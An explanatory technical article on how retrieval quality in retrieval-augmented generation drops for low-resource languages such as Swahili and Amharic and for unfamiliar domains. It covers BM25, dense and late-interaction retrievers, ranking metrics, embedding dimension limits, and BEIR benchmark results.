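# Retrieval quality in low-resource languages and unfamiliar domains, and its effect on grounded answers

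## How retrieval supplies the evidence for an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages in a collection of documents, and a language model uses them to answer a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge that its training did not supply, such as a client's files, a product catalogue or yesterday's news.

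Answering from retrieved text depends heavily on the search. When the search misses the right passage, the model can answer from what it learned in training, decline to answer, or work from text that does not contain the answer. Search tends to work best in English and on subjects that resemble the search model's training data, and less well in languages with little digital text and in specialised fields. Researchers have measured how large the drop is, which search methods still work well, and how often a failed search leads to a wrong answer.

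### One question, step by step

Take a user who types "Kariba dam height" into an assistant that searches an encyclopedia. (The Kariba Dam, on the Zambezi between Zambia and Zimbabwe, is 128 metres tall.)

Before a user asks a question, an indexing program cuts the documents into passages and stores them in a form that allows fast search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each for *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name. Fixed-length cuts are crude because they can fall in the middle of a thought. For example, the sentence that gives the height of the Kariba Dam may end up in a passage that never mentions Kariba.

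A first-stage retriever scores the whole collection against the query and returns a short list, typically a few hundred or a few thousand passages. It has to be fast, so its comparison is fairly shallow. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each candidate together and puts the list in a better order. The system pastes the top few passages, often numbered, into the language model's prompt next to the question. The language model then writes an answer, for example that a dam is 128 metres tall, and cites the number of the passage that supports it.

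In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls this sequence by choosing whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues point out that the stages are the same. An agent that searches five times therefore still depends on what each search returns.

### Scoring by words: BM25

BM25 is the standard lexical formula: it scores a passage by the query words that occur in it. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the version that the open-source search library Lucene uses:

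score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |D| / L))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The sum runs over the query words t. f is the number of times t occurs in passage D, |D| is the length of the passage, and L is the average passage length. IDF is calculated from N, the number of passages in the collection, and n, the number that contain t, and it is higher for rarer words. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the score is reduced for long passages.

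*A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives another version of the BM25 formula, with an extra factor of k₁ + 1 that multiplies every score equally and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Its IDF also omits the 1 inside the logarithm, which gives a negative weight to any word that occurs in more than half the passages. *Improving BM25 Code Retrieval Under Fixed Generic Tokenization* (2026) describes this difference between the classical and Lucene variants.

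Now score the query against two passages. The counts are invented: 1,000 passages with an average length of 10 words, of which 4 contain "kariba", 50 contain "dam" and 90 contain "height". That gives IDF weights of 5.40, 2.99 and 2.40. With the common settings k₁ = 1.2 and b = 0.75, the sums are:

| | A: "The Kariba Dam is 128 metres tall." | B: "Dam height is the height of a dam above its foundation." |
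|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 7 | 11 |
| k₁ · (1 − b + b · \|D\| / L) | 0.93 | 1.29 |
| "kariba" | 5.40 × 1/1.93 = 2.80 | 0 |
| "dam" | 2.99 × 1/1.93 = 1.55 | 2.99 × 2/3.29 = 1.82 |
| "height" | 0 | 2.40 × 2/3.29 = 1.46 |
| Score | 4.35 | 3.28 |

Passage A scores highest only because "Kariba" is a rare word. The word "tall" adds nothing to its score, although the user wants to know about height.

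If the user instead writes the query in Swahili, "urefu wa bwawa la Kariba", only the name matches the same English passages. Passage A's score drops to 2.80, tying with any other seven-word passage that mentions Kariba once, even one about fishing or hotels. BM25 therefore needs the query and the passages to be in one language, or a translation step in between, as Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit (2025) note in *Bridging Language Gaps*, their survey of retrieval across languages.

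BM25 needs no training, which makes it useful where training data is scarce. It does need a program that splits text into words, and it benefits from a stemmer, which strips endings so that "dams" matches "dam". On BEIR, a group of English test collections from many subject areas, Lù found that an English stemmer raised BM25's average ranking score from 38.4 to 39.7. Changing BM25's two constants from 1.2 and 0.75 to 0.9 and 0.4 had about as large an effect, raising the average from 39.9 to 41.1, though one dataset gained more than 13 points and another lost about 8. A system that beats BM25 by a point or two in a results table may therefore not beat it under different settings.

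### Scoring by learned representations

A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors, often with 768 dimensions. It scores a passage by the dot product of the two vectors, q · d = Σ qᵢdᵢ, or by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. For example, in three dimensions, suppose the query is (0.8, 0.6, 0), passage A is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and passage B is (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the dot product and cosine are equal, at 0.96 for A and 0.36 for B. The score doesn't directly depend on shared words, so the word "tall" in a passage can raise its score for a query about height. A Swahili query can in principle have a vector close to that of an English passage, but whether it does depends on how the retriever was trained.

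Learned sparse retrievers still represent text as weighted words, but a model sets the weights. SPLADE, the best-known family, assigns a weight to every term in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and most of the weights are zero. *Understanding Wacky Weights* (Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff, 2026) describes how the weights are computed. At each position in the text, the model produces a raw score z for each vocabulary term and converts it to log(1 + max(0, z)). The term's weight is the highest of these values over all positions. The match score is the dot product of the query's weights and the passage's weights. Passage A can therefore have a weight for "height" without containing the word. Some of the added terms make little sense. For example, earlier researchers found that SPLADE expanded the query "androgen receptor define" with a heavily weighted comma. Polyakov and colleagues removed such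 terms and found that they had mainly helped in the domain SPLADE was trained on and did little in unfamiliar ones. An English vocabulary is also of limited use for Burmese. *Milco* (2025) presents a multilingual learned sparse retriever that supports 39 languages.

Late interaction keeps one vector per token, which is a word or a piece of one. *ColBERT* (Khattab and Zaharia, 2020) introduced it with the formula S = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ). The retriever finds the most similar passage token for each query token, then adds up those similarities. If "kariba" matches "Kariba" at 0.95, "dam" matches "Dam" at 0.90 and "height" matches "tall" at 0.70, passage A scores 2.55. The retriever can compute the passage vectors in advance, as a dense retriever does, but the index is far larger because it holds a vector for every token.

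The usual type of reranker, a cross-encoder, takes the query and one passage as a single text and outputs a relevance score. This lets every word of the query affect how the model processes every word of the passage. However, the model must run in full for each pair, and nothing can be computed ahead of time. Khattab and Zaharia cite estimates that such rankers require 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as earlier models. Systems therefore apply them only to a short list of passages.

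### Measuring a ranked list

Three metrics are common in this field. All require gold passages, which someone has labelled as relevant to the query or as containing the answer. Suppose a collection holds three gold passages for a query, and the retriever puts one at rank 2, one at rank 5, and the third outside the top ten.

Recall@k is the share of gold passages in the top k. Here Recall@10 is 2/3, or 0.67, and Recall@3 is 1/3.

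For MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank), each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first gold passage, or zero if the top ten contain none, and the scores are averaged over all queries. This query scores 1/2 because its first gold passage is ranked second.

nDCG@10, normalised discounted cumulative gain, rewards every gold passage but discounts it by position: a passage at rank r earns 1/log₂(r + 1). The list earns 0.63 for rank 2 and 0.39 for rank 5, a total of 1.02. A perfect list would have gold passages at ranks 1, 2 and 3 and would earn 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13. Dividing the two gives 0.48. Where the labels distinguish highly relevant passages from marginal ones, better passages earn more. Many papers multiply the result by 100, so that 0.48 becomes 48.

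The accuracy of these scores depends on the relevance labels. A relevant passage that nobody has labelled counts as a miss, and this can happen often in a language with few annotators. The effect can be large even in English. On a task of finding tweets by their implied stance, *OBLIQ-IR* (Abdalla, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) lists the same commercial embedding model at 0.068 nDCG@10 under one set of labels and 0.132 under another.

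### Why recall sets a ceiling, and why rank still matters

If the first stage returns 100 candidates and a reranker keeps ten of them, those ten cannot include a gold passage that was missing from the 100. *LUCid* (2026), a paper on personalised assistants, gives a short proof of this.

Retrieval limits what a reranker can achieve, as the results of Abdalla and colleagues show. One of their tasks is to find mathematics problems whose solutions use the same reasoning technique, where the wording gives little help. Their dense retriever put 40.7% of the gold documents in its top 100. Reranking those 100 with a language model raised Recall@10 from 0.092 to 0.151 and nDCG@10 from 0.140 to 0.171. Recall@100 stayed at 0.407 because the reranker never received the other gold documents, nearly 60% of the total.

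How much a reranker helps also depends on how good the retriever's results already are. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) tested one reranker behind two retrievers on a standard set of web queries. The reranker added 0.197 nDCG@10 behind BM25 but only 0.013 behind E5, a dense retriever. E5 alone beat BM25 by 0.23, so replacing BM25 with E5 improved results slightly more than adding the reranker to BM25 did. A large gain from reranking in a low-resource language may therefore mostly reflect a weak first-stage retriever.

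Retrieval limits the evidence available to a model, but the model can sometimes answer correctly without any. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and found that it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage contained the answer. The model produced these answers from memory, so a reader who checks the cited passages will not find support for them. Memory is also likely to be less reliable for topics and languages that the training data barely covers.

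Searching again can also get around the ceiling, but not reliably. On the mathematics task, an agent built on GPT-5.2 that searched in several steps reached a Recall@100 of 0.387, slightly below what the dense retriever reached in a single search, though that retriever had been trained for this kind of query.

Rank matters because the prompt usually holds far fewer passages than the candidate list. If the system in the example above puts only the top three passages in the prompt, the model gets the gold passage at rank 2 but not the one at rank 5. A reranker that moved these two to ranks 1 and 2 would leave Recall@10 at 0.67 but double Recall@3 and raise nDCG@10 from 0.48 to 0.77. Including all the candidates would also get both passages into the prompt, but Tang and colleagues warn that longer contexts aggravate the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models make poor use of material far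 from the start and end of the prompt.

### Low-resource languages and zero-shot domains

A low-resource language has little text, and few labelled pairs of queries and passages, available for training models. Goworek and colleagues include Burmese and Swahili as examples, even though Swahili has tens of millions of speakers. They say English makes up around 90% of the training data of the most popular language models.

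A zero-shot domain is a subject area for which the retriever had no labelled training pairs. Researchers usually train retrievers on MS MARCO, a collection of about a million Bing queries and 9 million passages, and then test them on BEIR, whose collections include financial questions, scientific claims and papers on COVID-19. BM25 uses no training pairs in any domain, so the distinction hardly applies to it.

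Low-resource languages and unfamiliar domains often occur together. A clinic that wants answers from Burmese medical guidelines needs a retriever that can handle both Burmese and medical text. Testing the retriever only on Burmese encyclopedia articles or only on English medical papers would leave one of these abilities untested.

### Three language conditions

Papers on "multilingual retrieval" may be about any of three situations, and results from one do not carry over to the others.

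In same-language retrieval, the query and the passages are both in one language, such as Swahili. Words can match directly, so BM25 is usable. A dense retriever needs a good representation of Swahili but doesn't have to relate it to another language.

In cross-lingual retrieval, the query is in one language and the passages are in another, as when a Swahili question is used to search an English encyclopedia. This matters because the answer may not exist in any Swahili text. BM25 needs the query or the passages to be translated, while a dense retriever needs to produce similar vectors for text with the same meaning in both languages.

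When a collection contains passages in several languages, the retriever has to rank them all in one list, and a passage can rank high for its language rather than its content. Jang, Hong and Lim (2026) show this in *MIMO* with a multilingual model trained only on same-language pairs. In same-language examples, the query and its correct passage had cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.83. When the collection held four translations of the correct passage, the average similarity to them fell to 0.73 and 0.67, and the vectors clustered by language. The model averaged 31.4 on nDCG@20 over six mixed-language test sets, while the same base model reached 60.7 after training that pulled the languages' vectors together.

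Jang and colleagues also criticize recent multilingual benchmarks for mostly testing the same-language condition, one language at a time. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of good retrieval in the other two conditions.

The cleanest comparisons use the same documents in every condition. *NeuCLIRBench* (2025) describes a collection of Chinese, Persian and Russian documents that supports all three conditions, with English queries for cross-lingual searches. The *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) reports that, for the same-language condition in the related evaluation campaign, people translate the English queries as a native speaker would phrase them. A gap between same-language and cross-lingual scores then has more to do with crossing languages than with differences in document difficulty. However, none of the three languages is especially short of text, so the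 gap may be a different size for Swahili or Burmese.

### The kinds of evidence

Research on retrieval failures and their effect on answers comes in several forms, which support different conclusions.

- **Theory** explains why a trained retriever should weaken on text unlike its training data. It can predict where the trouble will be, but not how large.
- **Benchmark comparisons** run many retrievers over many domains or languages with one metric. They are the best source for how far performance falls on average, and they stop at the ranked list.
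- **Controlled studies in a single language** change the retriever or its training and hold the collection and queries fixed. This makes it possible to say what caused a difference, though perhaps only for that language.
- **Per-query analysis** looks at which questions each method loses. Two retrievers with equal averages may fail on different questions, in which case merging their lists can help.
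- **Interventions on the passages** bypass the search. The experimenter hands the model the correct passage, an irrelevant one, a false one or none, and records how the answer changes. This is the most direct evidence that retrieval affects answers, but hand-picked passages can differ from what a real retriever returns.
- **Correlations** between retrieval scores and answer scores show whether better search goes along with better answers across systems or questions. Some questions are simply hard for both the retriever and the model, so a correlation alone does not show that one failure caused the other.
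- **Whole-system tests** put real questions in a low-resource language through everything from search to answer. They come closest to what a user would get. If they score only the final answer, they cannot separate evidence that the model ignored from evidence that the search never found, a confusion that Tang and colleagues identify in much of RAG evaluation.

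## Why learned retrievers weaken on new languages and domains

A dense retriever learns which passages go with which queries from labelled pairs, most of which come from English web searches. It does worse on text such as Amharic news or pesticide instructions, for several possible reasons. Researchers have isolated some of these in experiments, while others are only consistent with the results. BM25 also has failures, several of which are common in the same languages where dense retrievers do poorly.

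### What contrastive training teaches

Most dense retrievers learn by minimising a contrastive loss, usually InfoNCE. Each training example has a query q, a passage p⁺ labelled as relevant, and some other passages p⁻, called negatives. The negatives are often the passages labelled as relevant to other queries in the same batch.

L = −log [ exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, p⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(q, p⁻)/τ) ) ]

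Here s is the similarity of two vectors, and τ is a small constant that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct passage when comparing it with the negatives, and training pushes this probability towards 1.

Suppose the query is "Kariba dam height" and the correct passage has a similarity of 0.96. One negative, a definition of dam height, is at 0.36. Another, about the height of the Cahora Bassa Dam, is at 0.90. With τ = 0.1, the fraction is 0.64 and the loss is 0.44, nearly all of it from the Cahora Bassa passage. Without that passage in the batch, the loss would have been 0.0025, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the query, even though it scores the passages about the two dams almost equally.

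A retriever learns the distinctions it needs to reject the negative examples in its training data. MS MARCO trains it to match short Bing queries with web passages that answer them, which may not teach it to distinguish two pesticides with similar names. What counts as relevant can also differ between datasets. In one BEIR collection, the query is an argument and the gold passage is a counterargument, so a model that favors passages agreeing with the query will rank the wrong ones first.

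This account predicts that accuracy falls as the new task gets further from the training pairs, and that labelled pairs from the new task restore it. Such pairs often help, but they don't always help much. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, fine-tuned two dense models on BRIGHT, a benchmark of complex questions that share few words with their gold passages. Average recall on the training questions reached 0.957 for the small model and 0.982 for the large one, but only 0.148 and 0.245 on held-out questions from the same categories. The models had fitted the pairs without learning a rule that carried over to new questions. The experiment used a single fine-tuning recipe, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that a better one may exist.

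### Tokenizers, scarce text and shared capacity

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary consists of strings that were frequent in a sample of text, so a common English word is usually one piece, while a word in a rarer language may be split into many.

The Amharic word for "dam", ግድብ (*gidib*), has three characters, each stored as three bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding. A byte-level tokenizer that has learned no Amharic sequences will split the word into nine pieces, none of which means anything alone, but it will normally keep the English word "dam" whole. Nine is the worst case, since multilingual tokenizers include some Amharic pieces.

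When a word is split into pieces, the model must assemble its meaning from pieces that also occur in unrelated words. Splitting also makes the text reach the model's length limit sooner. At nine pieces per word, a limit of 256 pieces leaves room for 28 words.

In *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?* (2021), Rust and colleagues replaced a multilingual model's tokenizer with one built for a single language, and scores rose on almost every task and language they tried. Tokenization is therefore the best isolated of the language mechanisms, but they tested it on tasks like tagging names and answering questions from a given text, not on searching a collection.

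Scarce text is a separate problem, because a retriever usually starts from a model trained on plain text, and English dominates that text. Developers can partly compensate by sampling rare languages more often. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau and colleagues did this for XLM-R, a 100-language model that many multilingual retrievers build on. They sampled each language in proportion to its share of the text raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 500 times as much text as another is sampled only about 6.5 times as often. However, this repeats the same sentences and adds no new words or facts.

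Conneau and colleagues also measured how adding languages affects a model of fixed size. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text, because they benefited from related ones. Beyond that, performance fell, which they called the "curse of multilinguality". Average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. The comparison isolates the number of languages fairly well, though again on a task other than retrieval.

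Alemneh, Mekonnen and de Rijke (2026), in *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, argue that retrieval suffers from the same curse, because a small Amharic-only retriever beat larger multilingual ones even after those had trained on the same Amharic pairs. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits the others, because the Amharic-only models had their own tokenizer and pretraining text, and the best of them used late interaction while the multilingual ones used single vectors. Alemneh and colleagues describe their results as comparisons of practical systems, not controlled tests of one factor.

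The right fix depends on the cause. A larger model should help if the retriever lacks capacity, but it will help less if the vocabulary splits Amharic words into fragments, and it can't supply missing text.

### Rare names, query style and passage length

Retrieval can fail within a single language when the subject changes. Goworek and colleagues note that general-purpose multilingual models often do poorly in specialised fields such as law and medicine, where the vocabulary and the relations between terms differ from those in ordinary text.

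Rare names are the clearest case. For *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino and colleagues built simple questions from a database of facts, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" A dense retriever trained on Natural Questions put a passage with the answer in its top 20 for about half of the questions, compared with about 70% for BM25. On Natural Questions itself, the dense retriever did better than BM25.

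Because the questions follow templates, the name can change while the wording stays fixed, which isolates the effect of the name. The dense retriever handled common names but not rare ones, unless its training had included the same question pattern, so rarity alone doesn't fully explain the failures.

*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) proposes a reason why dense retrievers lose names. A dense retriever compresses a text of any length into a fixed-size vector, and training favours information that helps predict the relevant passage. If "a musician's birthplace" was usually enough to find the passage in training, the vector need not identify the musician. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that these "blind spots" follow patterns regular enough for small classifiers to predict.

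The effect of query style is harder to isolate. Reza, Maria and Nimi (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval Fail?*, found that a dense retriever put the gold passage in its top ten for 97% of formal Bengali safety queries but only 9% of farmers' colloquial ones. The two sets of queries also cover different topics, so wording may not account for the entire gap. Testing the same questions in both styles would separate the two effects.

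Passage length matters because the retriever represents every passage, long or short, with a vector of the same size. Suppose a passage has n sentences on unrelated subjects, each with a vector of length 1 at right angles to the others, and the retriever averages them. A query that exactly matches one sentence then has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with the passage, which is 1 for a single sentence, 0.5 for four and 0.32 for ten. A short, vaguely related passage with a similarity of 0.4 would rank above the ten-sentence passage that contains the answer. Real sentences in a passage overlap in meaning, so the actual loss is smaller.

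Late interaction partly avoids this by keeping its token vectors separate. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) points out that ordinary dense retrievers also compute token vectors, but training directly corrects only the pooled vector. Reza and colleagues found that either passage length or the embedding model's task setting could change Recall@10 by a factor of seven, so a configuration error can look like a retriever's weakness in a language.

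### What a single vector cannot represent

The number of dimensions in a dense retriever's vectors also limits which sets of documents it can return, and training cannot remove this limit. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, so that each document is a number, and three documents sit at 1, 2 and 3. The score is the query's number times the document's. A positive query ranks the documents 3, 2, 1 and a negative query reverses the order, so the top two can be {2, 3} or {1, 2} but never {1, 3}. Two dimensions are enough to return any pair, because the three documents can be spaced evenly on a circle around the origin, where a query pointing directly away from one returns the other two.

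Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, give the general version:

1. Write the relevance labels as a table with a row for each query and a column for each document, using +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant.
2. Write the retriever's scores as a second table. If the vectors have d dimensions, this table has rank at most d, meaning that every row is a combination of at most d basic rows.
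3. If the ranking is correct, each query has a cutoff between its relevant and irrelevant scores. Subtract that cutoff from the row. The signs now match the labels, and the rank has gone up by at most 1.
4. The *sign rank* of the labels is the lowest rank of any table with those signs. So d must be at least the sign rank minus 1.

The sign rank of a table of relevance labels can be arbitrarily high, so for any number of embedding dimensions there is some set of labels that a dense retriever cannot satisfy.

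The argument does not show that ordinary search comes close to the limit. Weller and colleagues considered collections where every group of k documents is the right answer to some query. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) explain why the sign rank of such a collection's table is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. For pairs, the bound is 5. If each document has a different number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴), a query's scores form a polynomial of degree four in t. Its four roots can be chosen so that it is positive at any two documents and negative at all the others.

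For 46 documents, this construction guarantees a margin (the gap between the scores and the cutoff) of only about 0.00000001, which is smaller than the rounding error in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A usable margin requires more dimensions, but Bangachev and colleagues prove that the number needed for close to the best possible margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of documents.

Weller and colleagues also estimated the limit by experiment, dropping the text and using the InfoNCE loss to adjust the vectors directly to fit the labels for every pair of documents. With 45 dimensions this worked up to about 600 documents, and a curve fitted to the results gave a limit of 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with the sigmoid loss and needed close to 5 dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents. The original curve therefore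 mostly reflects the limits of optimizing with InfoNCE rather than the capacity of the vectors.

### The LIMIT dataset

To test real retrievers, Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a collection of 50,000 short English documents that each list things a person likes. Its 1,000 queries take the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has two gold documents. All of the gold documents come from a set of 46, which can form 1,035 pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

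| Retriever | Type | Recall@100, 50,000 documents | Recall@2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Lexical | 93.6 | 97.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | Late interaction | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| Promptriever | Dense | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embed | Dense | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embed | Dense | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic | Dense | 3.3 | 19.4 |

These results are very poor for such an easy task. Too few dimensions cannot be the main cause, because the directly adjusted vectors solved the 46-document version with 12, and Promptriever has 4,096.

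To find the cause, Wikum and colleagues kept a model's document vectors fixed and searched, for each query, for the vector that would best rank its gold documents. Across 20 datasets from LIMIT, BRIGHT and BEIR, these vectors gave recall of at least 95% in nearly every case, even with a small document model. Recall with the retrievers' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50%. The higher figure is an optimistic upper bound, because the search uses the answers, while a real query encoder has only the query's words. Still, it shows that the documents could be found and that the retriever put the query in the wrong part of the vector space.

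On the LIMIT benchmark, a fine-tuned single-vector Qwen3 model learned the training queries perfectly but had a recall of only 0.068 on held-out queries, even though every gold document had appeared in training. A fine-tuned late-interaction model reached 0.998. Late interaction can match "quokkas" in the query directly to "quokkas" in the document, while a single-vector model has to learn where to place each new word in its embedding space.

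Wikum and colleagues also prove that a query encoder can be hard to learn even when a small network could solve the task perfectly. They construct a task in which changing one keyword can completely change the correct documents. Any learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to solve it. The task is artificial, and a learner that can inspect individual examples solves it quickly.

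Researchers disagree about whether training can fix retrievers' poor results on LIMIT. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up study as evidence that fine-tuning recovers much of the gap. Wikum and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that fine-tuned dense models struggle to generalise. Their own results support this reading, as do those of Weller and colleagues, whose model reached only 2.8% Recall@10 after training on similar queries about other attributes.

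Agarwal and colleagues prove that some queries need very large single vectors. These queries combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways, such as a search for a shirt that is red or blue *and* cotton or linen. The required dimension grows exponentially with the number of conditions, whereas the size of a late-interaction representation grows only polynomially. On a shopping benchmark of such queries, late interaction scored about twice as high as single vectors even after fine-tuning.

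These results are all in English, so the dimension limit cannot by itself explain why a retriever does worse in Amharic, where its vectors have the same number of dimensions. The limit could contribute if the model confined Amharic text to a small region of the space and so used fewer of its dimensions, but none of these experiments tests that.

### How word matching fails

Because BM25 counts only exact matches, anything that changes the form of a word reduces its contribution to exactly zero.

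Inflection is the most common cause. The Swahili for "dam" is *bwawa* and the plural is *mabwawa*, so a stemmer that strips only endings will not connect them. In Amharic, the plural of ግድብ is ግድቦች. The third character changes because it also carries the vowel, so searching for the singular as a string will not find the plural. A good stemmer for the language solves this, where one exists. Search systems can also index short runs of characters as well as words, as Reza and colleagues did for Bengali. The two Amharic forms would then share the pair ግድ.

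**Missing word boundaries** cause trouble in languages such as Thai and Burmese, which don't put spaces between words. A program that splits only at spaces treats the Thai phrase for "height of the Kariba Dam" as one long word, so a query for เขื่อน ("dam") will not match it. Software that finds word boundaries can make mistakes with strings such as ตากลม, which can be split as ตา กลม ("round eyes") or ตาก ลม ("to be out in the wind"). If it splits the query one way and the passage the other, they won't match.

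BM25 handles synonyms poorly in every language. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small LIMIT collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. BM25 then scored lower than most of the dense retrievers it had beaten on the original collection.

**Different scripts and spellings** cause the most severe failures. When Reza and colleagues searched Bengali passages with English queries, BM25's Recall@10 fell from 0.506 to 0.004, about what random selection would give. Spelling can also vary within a language. Amharic has several letters for the same sound, so writers can spell "sun" as ፀሐይ or ጸሀይ, and BM25 treats these as unrelated words unless a program normalises them first.

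### Two queries

In the 46-document LIMIT collection with synonyms, the gold documents for the query "Who likes glasses?" contain "spectacles", so "glasses" contributes nothing to their BM25 scores. The word "likes" occurs in all 46 documents, which gives it an IDF of ln(1 + 0.5/46.5), or about 0.01. BM25 therefore cannot usefully distinguish the gold documents from the rest, even if its two constants are changed. A dense retriever has a reasonable chance of finding them, because "glasses" and "spectacles" appear in similar contexts in ordinary English text.

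Suppose a system searches a Wikipedia index of 21 million passages for "Where was Arve Furset born?", and that "Furset" occurs in 5 passages and "born" in a million. Their IDF weights are about 15.2 and 3.0, so BM25 ranks the few passages containing the name near the top. A dense retriever may produce a vector that means roughly "birthplace of a Scandinavian person" and return a biography of somebody else. This failure is likely but not certain, because the model may have encountered the name in training.

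If a user types the second query in Amharic and the passages are in English, both methods are likely to perform poorly. BM25 has no shared words to match, and the dense retriever has to match a name that was rare in its training data, written in a script that was also rare there.

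## Benchmark results on unfamiliar domains

In 2021, dense retrievers that easily beat BM25 on web search often lost to it on tests covering other subjects. Newer dense retrievers beat BM25 on most of the same tests, some by wide margins. Part of the improvement may come from training on data from these tests or similar data, because the tests are public and several come with training data.

### How BEIR tests transfer

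*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) combines 18 English test collections covering nine kinds of search, such as checking claims, finding duplicate questions and predicting which papers an article cites. The collections range from about 3,600 to about 15 million documents. Retrievers search each collection zero-shot and are scored by nDCG@10.

On MS MARCO, BM25 scored 0.228, while the dense retrievers ANCE and TAS-B, which were trained on it, scored 0.388 and 0.408. On the 18 other collections, ANCE averaged 7.4% below BM25 and TAS-B 2.8% below. DPR, an earlier dense retriever trained on four question-answering datasets, averaged 47.7% below. It beat BM25 only on Natural Questions, one of its four training datasets.

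Systems that compare the query and passage word by word did better. ColBERT, a late-interaction model, scored 2.5% higher than BM25 on average. A cross-encoder that reranked BM25's top 100 results scored 11% higher on average. It scored higher than BM25 on 16 of the 18 collections and lower only on the two argument-retrieval collections, where the task is least like web search.

The averages combine very different results on individual collections. TAS-B beat BM25 on eight collections and lost on ten. On Natural Questions it scored 0.463 against BM25's 0.329, but on Touché-2020, a collection of arguments on controversial topics, it scored 0.162 against 0.367. Some of its losses had more to do with document length than with vocabulary. On TREC-COVID, a collection of papers about COVID-19, TAS-B returned documents with a median length of ten words, compared with 160 for ANCE. Thakur and colleagues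 traced this bias toward short documents to the loss function used in training.

The relevance labels also favoured BM25. Annotators judged only documents that earlier search systems had returned, and unlabelled documents count as misses. On TREC-COVID, the annotators had not seen 31.8% of the documents in TAS-B's top-ten results, compared with 6.4% for BM25. Thakur and colleagues labelled 980 of the missing query-document pairs without knowing which system had returned them. With these labels added, BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while the score of ANCE, a dense retriever, rose from 0.654 to 0.735.

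They repeated the labelling only for this collection, which had drawn its candidates from many systems. The bias could be worse in a collection such as BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions whose creators found candidates by matching terms. BM25's lead in 2021 was therefore probably smaller than the published scores suggest.

### Newer encoders against the same baseline

In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) ran BM25 and five dense encoders on seven of the BEIR collections. The encoders range from MiniLM, released in 2021 with 22 million parameters, to Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, released in 2025 with 596 million. The other three are BGE models from 2023. All scores are nDCG@10.

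| Collection | BM25 | MiniLM | BGE-small | BGE-base | BGE-large | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.720 | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.699 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 0.236 | 0.369 | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.443 | 0.467 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.325 | 0.316 | 0.337 | 0.368 | 0.369 | 0.355 |
| ArguAna (counterarguments) | 0.414 | 0.502 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.674 |
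| SciDocs (citations) | 0.158 | 0.216 | 0.197 | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.227 |
| TREC-COVID (COVID-19 papers) | 0.656 | 0.473 | 0.666 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.892 |
| Quora (duplicate questions) | 0.789 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.872 |

BM25 scores higher in only four of the 35 comparisons, three of them against MiniLM. On FiQA, Qwen3 scores almost twice as high as BM25. BM25 averages 0.463 across the seven collections, compared with 0.551 for BGE-large and 0.598 for Qwen3.

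Chauhan and Agarwal found BM25 roughly tied with the three BGE models on TREC-COVID, an apparent exception, but they ran the BGE models without the short instruction that the developers recommend adding to each query. With the instruction, the BGE scores on this collection rose by 0.09 to 0.11, which would put all three models clearly ahead of BM25.

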